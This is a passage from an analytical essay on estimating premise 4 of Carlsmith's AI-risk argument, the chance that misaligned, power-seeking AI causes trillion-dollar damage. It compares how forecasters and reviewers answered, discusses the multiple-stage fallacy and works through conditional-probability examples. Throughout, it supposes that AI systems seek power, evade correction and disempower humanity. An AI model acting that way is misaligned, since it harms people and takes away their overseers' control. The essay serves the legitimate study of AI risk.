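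Their answers also varied more than the reviewers' did, from 0.001% to 100%. The two people at the extremes both gave premise 3 a probability of 100%, so they disagree only about what that premise leaves open. An answer of 0.001% means that, even with such systems available, the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070 is 1 in 100,000. That is very hard to defend, because it requires near certainty that the systems will have modest aims or limited abilities, or that every organization will hold back from deploying them or catch them in time.

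The ten superforecasters listed as AI experts had a median of 13.5% for premise 4, while the eleven listed as non-experts had a median of 40%. This counts against the idea that only people unfamiliar with AI give low answers, though both groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Carlsmith published links to most of the written reviews and said that their arguments hadn't changed his views much so far. He suspected that the forecasters' advantage, if they have one, may come from how they weigh the considerations rather than from noticing new ones. If so, their essays may not show why their estimates are good, and it is also difficult for readers to check whether they are, because it is easier to examine an argument than a judgment about how much each consideration matters.

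Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat, reasoning that if high numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it, low ones should reduce it. The change was small partly because he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. This doubt seems fair for a premise about events up to 2070, but it applies at least as strongly to the reviewers, since Open Philanthropy did not choose them for their forecasting records.

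The typical superforecaster was much less worried than Carlsmith that AI power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith puts the probability at 13.5%. Twenty of the original 21 superforecasters gave numbers for all of the first four premises, and multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median gives only about 3%. The same calculation for the ten reviewers who gave all four answers gives about 7%. Multiplying the superforecasters' final medians for the four premises instead gives about 10%, which is close to Carlsmith's figure mostly because of the order of the arithmetic. A product of medians combines different people's answers and may not match anyone's actual view.

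### Different readings of the question

Some of the disagreement arose because the reviewers interpreted the question differently. Garfinkel wasn't sure what counted as misaligned power-seeking in premise 3, since some of it might be mild or harmless. He told Open Philanthropy that he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness", which Carlsmith's wording doesn't require.

The choice can change the answer for premise 4 even if the assessor's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an assessor sees a 40% chance that systems with at least a slight tendency to seek power will be hard to avoid, and a 15% chance that this will be true of systems with a serious tendency. Only the serious kind could do a trillion dollars of damage, and there is a 50% chance they would. The probability of both premises together is then 7.5% either way. With Garfinkel's reading, the assessor gives 15% for premise 3 and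 50% for premise 4, but without the minimum, the numbers are 40% and about 19%. This might explain part of the gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith, because they gave a higher number for premise 3 and a lower one for premise 4. It can't explain all of it, because the product of the two numbers is also lower for the typical superforecaster.

Garfinkel was also unsure what a trillion dollars of damage would look like. The possibilities he listed include wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, a policy that slows economic growth, the collapse of a valuable company and costly political unrest. Some of these would require much more frightening systems than others. A bad policy that costs a trillion dollars might come from a system with modest aims and a lot of influence, while a deliberate pandemic would suggest a far more dangerous system. He said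 he would rather skip premise 4 and estimate the probability of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous on this point.

Reviewers may also have pictured disempowerment differently. Garfinkel asked whether AI systems would take control from humans gradually over years or all at once in a single disaster. Carlsmith replied that he gave the most weight to scenarios in which some systems gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or misaligned systems around the world separately gain power over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years. A reviewer who imagines a sudden seizure of power will treat premises 4 and 5 as almost the same event, while one who imagines decades of gradual loss will expect damage to pass a trillion dollars long before people lose control, and may give premise 4 a much higher probability than premise 5.

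Aschenbrenner distinguished between subtle misalignment and elaborate, long-running deception, and said that subtle misalignment made up the vast majority of his 40% for premise 3. His example of subtle misalignment is a system that tries to maximize economic output and neglects opera. It isn't obvious how such a system would do a trillion dollars of damage by *seeking power*. His comparison with climate change suggests that he may have had side effects in mind, but damage from side effects alone doesn't count toward the premise. If he counted such damage, his 65% is for a broader question than Carlsmith's 65%, and the match between them means even less.

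Reviewers also interpreted "APS system" differently. Soares said he would use his own idea of a dangerous system, one capable of long and deep chains of thought, and that this might explain some of his disagreement with Carlsmith. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and the published results average them. Carlsmith also notes in his table that Anonymous 2's answer for premise 1 could mean either above 99% or above 0.99%.

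But different readings don't explain everything, and the best evidence is the contrast between Anonymous 1 and Kokotajlo. They gave premise 3 similar probabilities, 80% and 75%, so neither was describing a world they thought nearly impossible. They also gave premise 5 similar probabilities, 90% and 95%, so both expected a trillion-dollar failure to lead to disempowerment. Yet Anonymous 1 gave premise 4 a probability of 10%, and Kokotajlo gave it 90%. If Anonymous 1 had changed only that answer to 90%, their overall probability of catastrophe would have risen from 2% to about 20%.

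Anonymous 1 was relying on warning shots. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of optimism about AI depends on them, and that there are many ways of not getting suitable ones. He also doubted that civilization would respond adequately. Carlsmith's table ties several of Kokotajlo's other objections to other premises. It doesn't tie his point about warning shots to any premise, but that point bears directly on this one. Better definitions wouldn't resolve the disagreement between these two reviewers, because they expect different things from people who have just seen an AI system do something alarming.

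## Combining the judgments into a probability

Premise 4 is true only if several things go wrong in turn, so strong doubt about any one of them lowers the probability of the whole premise. A single expectation, such as how people will respond to warnings, can therefore change that probability by 80 percentage points. An assessor who estimates each step separately can see which of her beliefs is responsible for the final probability.

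### A procedure

1. Imagine a world where premises 1 to 3 are true, and write down a few facts about it: roughly when the first APS systems appeared, how many organizations can build them, and why training failed to remove the power-seeking.
2. Estimate the chance that people deploy such systems widely, with access to things worth taking.
3. Suppose they do. Estimate the chance that the systems seek power on a large scale, counting many small grabs together.
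4. Suppose that happens too. Estimate the chance that the harm passes $1 trillion before people correct the problem.
5. Multiply the three estimates.
6. Put the steps aside, estimate the premise directly, and compare the two answers.

By referring back to the notes from the first step, an assessor can make sure her later estimates all describe the same world. The reason training failed, for example, affects how ambitious the systems are likely to be. If she can't choose between two such worlds, she can go through the steps once for each and average the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks that world is.

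The multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. For any three events, the chance that all of them happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Multiplying the probabilities is exact however closely the events are connected, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose an assessor thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, there is a 40% chance that the systems are widely deployed and, if they are, a 10% chance that the harm exceeds a trillion dollars. In a careless world, wide deployment is certain, and the harm has a 90% chance of exceeding a trillion dollars. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that widely deployed systems always seek power on a large scale.

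Suppose an assessor thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, the chance of wide deployment is 40%, and the chance that it then causes great harm is 10%. In a careless world, those chances are 100% and 90%. The probability of both steps is therefore (0.4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 2, or 47%. Multiplying the average chances, 70% and 50%, gives 35%, which is too low. Wide deployment is evidence that the world is careless, so after supposing it, the assessor should raise her estimate of the chance of great harm from 50% to 67%.

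### A worked example

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. The first column reproduces Carlsmith's 65%, though he never divides that figure into steps. The second column changes only the last step.

| | Pessimist about correction | Optimist about correction |
|---|---|---|
| People deploy the systems widely. | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The systems seek power on a large scale, given wide deployment. | 0.85 | 0.85 |
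| The harm passes $1 trillion before correction, given the steps above. | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Premise 4 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The 0.90 is high because, given premises 2 and 3, the incentives are already strong and the systems look attractive. The remaining 0.10 allows for a ban or unusual restraint. The 0.85 in the second row is below 1 because some systems may have short time horizons or easily satisfied aims. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's doubts about the scale of power-seeking might put 0.50 there instead, which would lower the pessimist's answer to 38%.

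The last row before the total combines capability with opportunity, because harm can stay small if the systems are too weak or if people stop them. The pessimist's 0.85 might be the product of a 0.95 chance that the systems are capable enough and a 0.89 chance that people then fail to stop them in time. The optimist can agree about capability and still get 0.13 by putting the chance that people fail at 0.14.

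Changing the estimate for opportunity alone can therefore move the result across most of the reviewers' range. With motivation held at 0.85 and capability at 0.95, an assessor who is sure that people will deploy the systems and fail to stop them gets 81%, while the optimist gets 10%. To reach 95%, the first assessor would also have to be nearly certain about motivation and capability.

The optimist's 0.13 is less extreme than it may look, since it is close to the 12.5% chance, in the earlier example, of missing three independent opportunities to fix a problem. In the version of that example with competent and incompetent worlds, the chance was about 36%, and putting 0.36 in the last row gives about 28% for premise 4. Two assessors can therefore agree that people have an even chance of fixing the problem after the first failure and still give premise 4 probabilities that differ by a factor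 of almost three.

The direct estimate can reveal this kind of difference. Suppose the optimist gets 10% from the steps but 30% when she considers the premise as a whole. Given her first two numbers, the last step would have to be about 0.39 to reach 30%. She can then ask whether she believes that figure. If she realizes that she wrongly treated the three opportunities as independent, she should move most of the way to 30%. But if the 30% came from picturing one vivid disaster, she may have better reason to keep the 10%.

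### What a change in premise 4 does to the total

With Carlsmith's other five probabilities fixed, raising premise 4 from 10% to 95% raises the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from about 0.8% to about 7.5%. The chance that premises 1 to 4 all hold, resulting in a trillion-dollar disaster, rises from about 2% to about 20%, so the choice also matters a great deal to anyone worried about the disaster itself.

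Changing the probability of premise 4 can lower the total much more than it can raise it. Raising it from 65% to 100% would multiply the total by only 1.5, while raising premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 100% would multiply it by 2.5. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's total is ten times too low therefore can't justify that by raising premise 4 alone.

These figures are right only if the other credences should stay the same, but a change to premise 4 often calls for a change to premise 5. Carlsmith's credences imply a 26% chance that premises 4 and 5 are both true, given the first three. Suppose an assessor raises her credence in premise 4 to 95% only because she decides to count more disasters that people can contain. She hasn't changed her mind about how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity, so the 26% should stay the same. Her credence in premise 5 should then fall to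 26/95, or about 27%, which leaves the chance of existential catastrophe at 5.1%.

| Premise 4 | Reason for the number | Premise 5 | Both premises | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | These are Carlsmith's credences. | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 95% | All the added disasters are containable. | 27% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 95% | The added disasters are as dangerous as the others. | 40% | 38% | 7.5% |
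| 95% | All the added disasters end in disempowerment. | 59% | 56% | 11.1% |
| 30% | People prevent only disasters they would have contained anyway. | 87% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 10% | People prevent dangerous and containable disasters equally well. | 40% | 4% | 0.8% |

The same 95% for premise 4 can leave the total unchanged or more than double it, depending on which futures the assessor adds or removes, so she has to say which. She also can't lower premise 4 to 10% and keep the 26% probability that premises 3 and 4 are both true, because they can't both be true more often than premise 4 is.

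*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues for keeping the two premises separate despite this dependence, because evidence for one step toward catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is easier than showing that people could never recover from it. An experiment that makes a trillion-dollar cyberattack look more likely should raise the probability of premise 4, but it may provide very little evidence about whether humanity would regain control afterward.

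Dependence between premises also affects the range an assessor should report. Carlsmith got his range of about 1% to 40% by setting the probabilities of all the premises low or all of them high. He also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread somewhat because random draws are seldom all low or all high. He noted that this method misses some correlations. For example, if careless governments would make several premises more likely at once, a very high overall probability is less unusual than independent draws suggest.

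A single probability can be an average of very different estimates held by the same person. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The problem is smaller for premise 4 but still exists. An assessor who says 50% may think the probability is 10% if developers learn to detect hidden aims and 90% if they don't. She should bet at 50%, but other people learn more from the two separate estimates, which show what evidence would change her mind.

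### The objection to multiplying

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method tends to give answers that are much too low. If an argument has *n* steps and people try to look reasonably uncertain about each one, they will drift toward giving each step 50%, which makes the total 1 in 2^*n*. Six steps give about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the format more than the evidence.

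The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

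Silver knew that he should assume success in the earlier stages when he judged the later ones, but Arbital suggests that this is hard to do thoroughly. A candidate who has won four contests against expectations is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and people adjust to this more fully when they see those wins than when they imagine them. The page adds that people avoid extreme probabilities and overlook routes that skip a stage. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates that the last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

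One surprising nomination is not enough evidence that staged forecasts are usually too low, and even the 2% forecast may have been reasonable in August. The objection is stronger when it considers what happened to the later numbers once the earlier stages came true. That part applies directly to premise 4, which comes after three others.

It also applies to the procedure above, which splits premise 4 into three more steps. An assessor who gives each step 50% gets 12.5%. If she splits each step in two and gives all six 50%, she gets 1.6% without having learned anything. To get Carlsmith's 65%, she has to give each of the three steps about 87%. If she refuses to go above 90% on any of them, she can't get more than 73%, however strong the evidence is.

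Even people who know about the problem find it hard to avoid. Soares estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe using three premises. When he quickly put numbers on all six, he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem.

A more recent dispute concerns an estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he listed five ways humanity might avoid extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI. He gave a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people shut the systems down after near misses, and 20% that the systems can't defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He anticipated the charge of committing the fallacy and said he had explicitly assumed each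 time that the other stages had failed.

Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, answered that telling yourself you have done this isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog had also appealed to the "outside view on each step", meaning the general uncertainty an outsider would have about that step. Harms objected that this doesn't work deep inside a chain of suppositions, where an assessor should ask what the world would be like if the earlier suppositions were true. He showed that the same habit can also produce high estimates of risk. If someone splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance of extinction within the century is 63%.

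The 60% estimate for shutting systems down doesn't answer premise 4, because the wording that Harms and Bentham's Bulldog agreed on allows the shutdown to come after a conflict with casualties. Some of those conflicts could cost more than a trillion dollars, so premise 4 could be true in many of the futures that count as successes.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection in his report. He replies that merging steps can hide real conjunctions, because stating a claim in fewer words doesn't make it more likely. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on the next New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone judging this prediction *should* consider the parts separately and multiply their probabilities. He also argued that if a common cause links several steps, a good version of the argument should name that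 cause and give it its own probability.

This reply is mostly right about premise 4. People could deploy misaligned systems that turn out to have small ambitions, or correct ambitious ones before they do much harm, so the three steps are separate questions. But carelessness affects both deployment and correction. If an assessor's answer depends mainly on how careless people are, she should estimate that first and then go through the steps for each case, as in the example of the careful and careless worlds.

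### Starting from survival

Carlsmith also restated the argument in positive terms, giving the chance that each premise is *false*: 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 95%. This version may help readers who feel that doubting any claim is cautious. Soares replied that it doesn't affect his objection, since humanity still needs only one of the six to go well. He wanted an argument in which several things all have to go *right*. Lifland's complaint about treating the task as avoiding catastrophe leads to the same exercise, because certain things must also go right for no organization to deploy a dangerous system.

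For premise 4, such an argument might require that warnings come while failures still do little damage, that people fix the cause and not just the behavior they noticed, and that the fix reaches the least careful company and lasts until 2070. The optimist from the worked example might well give each of these 80%. Multiplying them gives only a 51% chance of staying below a trillion dollars, so her probability for premise 4 rises from 10% to 49%, although she is still optimistic about every step.

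The 49% isn't necessarily more accurate. Carlsmith replied to Soares that an argument of this kind depends on whether humanity needs every item on the list. Damage might stay low even if all three requirements fail, because the systems turn out to want very little. A list of requirements for safety tends to overstate the danger because it leaves out other ways of being safe, and a list of steps toward disaster tends to understate it because it leaves out other routes to disaster. An assessor who gets 10% one way and 49% the other should look for what each list omits before settling on a number between them.

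*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) also organizes the problem around the ways humanity might survive, so that catastrophe requires all of them to fail. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a commentary on an earlier version of that article, argues that someone with no idea whether each layer of protection will hold should think catastrophe more likely than it first appears, because the layers are related. If there are four layers and each has an even chance of failing, the chance that all fail is about 6% if they are independent but 50% if they always fail together.

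Assessors can still multiply probabilities when they add a route they had left out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up the probabilities of two separate paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the same arithmetic works for premise 4. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one enormous failure causes over a trillion dollars in damage and, if that doesn't happen, a 20% chance that many small failures together do. The total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. The 0.70 is the chance that no enormous failure occurs, and multiplying by it avoids counting the same future twice.

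### Checking against the three-premise version

In the three-premise version of his argument, Carlsmith gives credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The 35% is for the difficulty of building safe systems. It is a little below the 40% he gives premise 3 of the longer version because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Without such incentives, he expects unsafe systems to have more trouble looking attractive enough to deploy.

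Every catastrophe that fits the six premises also fits the three, so the short version should never give a lower total. Here its total is lower than the six-premise product of 5.1%. Raising the probability of its last step, disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, from 20% to about 23% would remove the inconsistency. That difference is well within the roughness of Carlsmith's numbers, but totals of 5% and 15% would mean that one version contained a serious mistake.

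The short version also sets a minimum for premise 4. If AI systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, they have sought power in a high-impact way, so an assessor who gives the last short step 20% should give premise 4 at least about 20%. An answer of 10% would mean that she had imagined different scenarios for the two estimates. How far above 20% she should go depends on how likely she thinks it is that AI systems will seek power in a high-impact way without disempowering humanity.

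### Common errors

| Error | How it shows in the estimate |
|---|---|
| The assessor counts doubt about premise 3 again. | Her answer for premise 4 falls in proportion whenever she becomes more hopeful about training safe systems. |
| She forgets the conditions. | She gives premise 4 the same number as a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2070, which is right only if premises 1 to 3 are certain. |
| She pictures only takeovers. | Premise 5 is close to 100%, and premise 4 is no higher than the last step of the short version. |
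| She judges each step in isolation. | Her number for correction is the same whether she supposes wide deployment or not, and her direct estimate is well above the product. |
| She chooses middling numbers. | Dividing a step in two sharply lowers the answer, although she has learned nothing new. |
| She follows a single story. | Adding another way to reach a trillion dollars leaves her answer unchanged. |
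| She changes premise 4 alone. | The chance that premises 4 and 5 are both true moves, although her view of disempowerment hasn't. |
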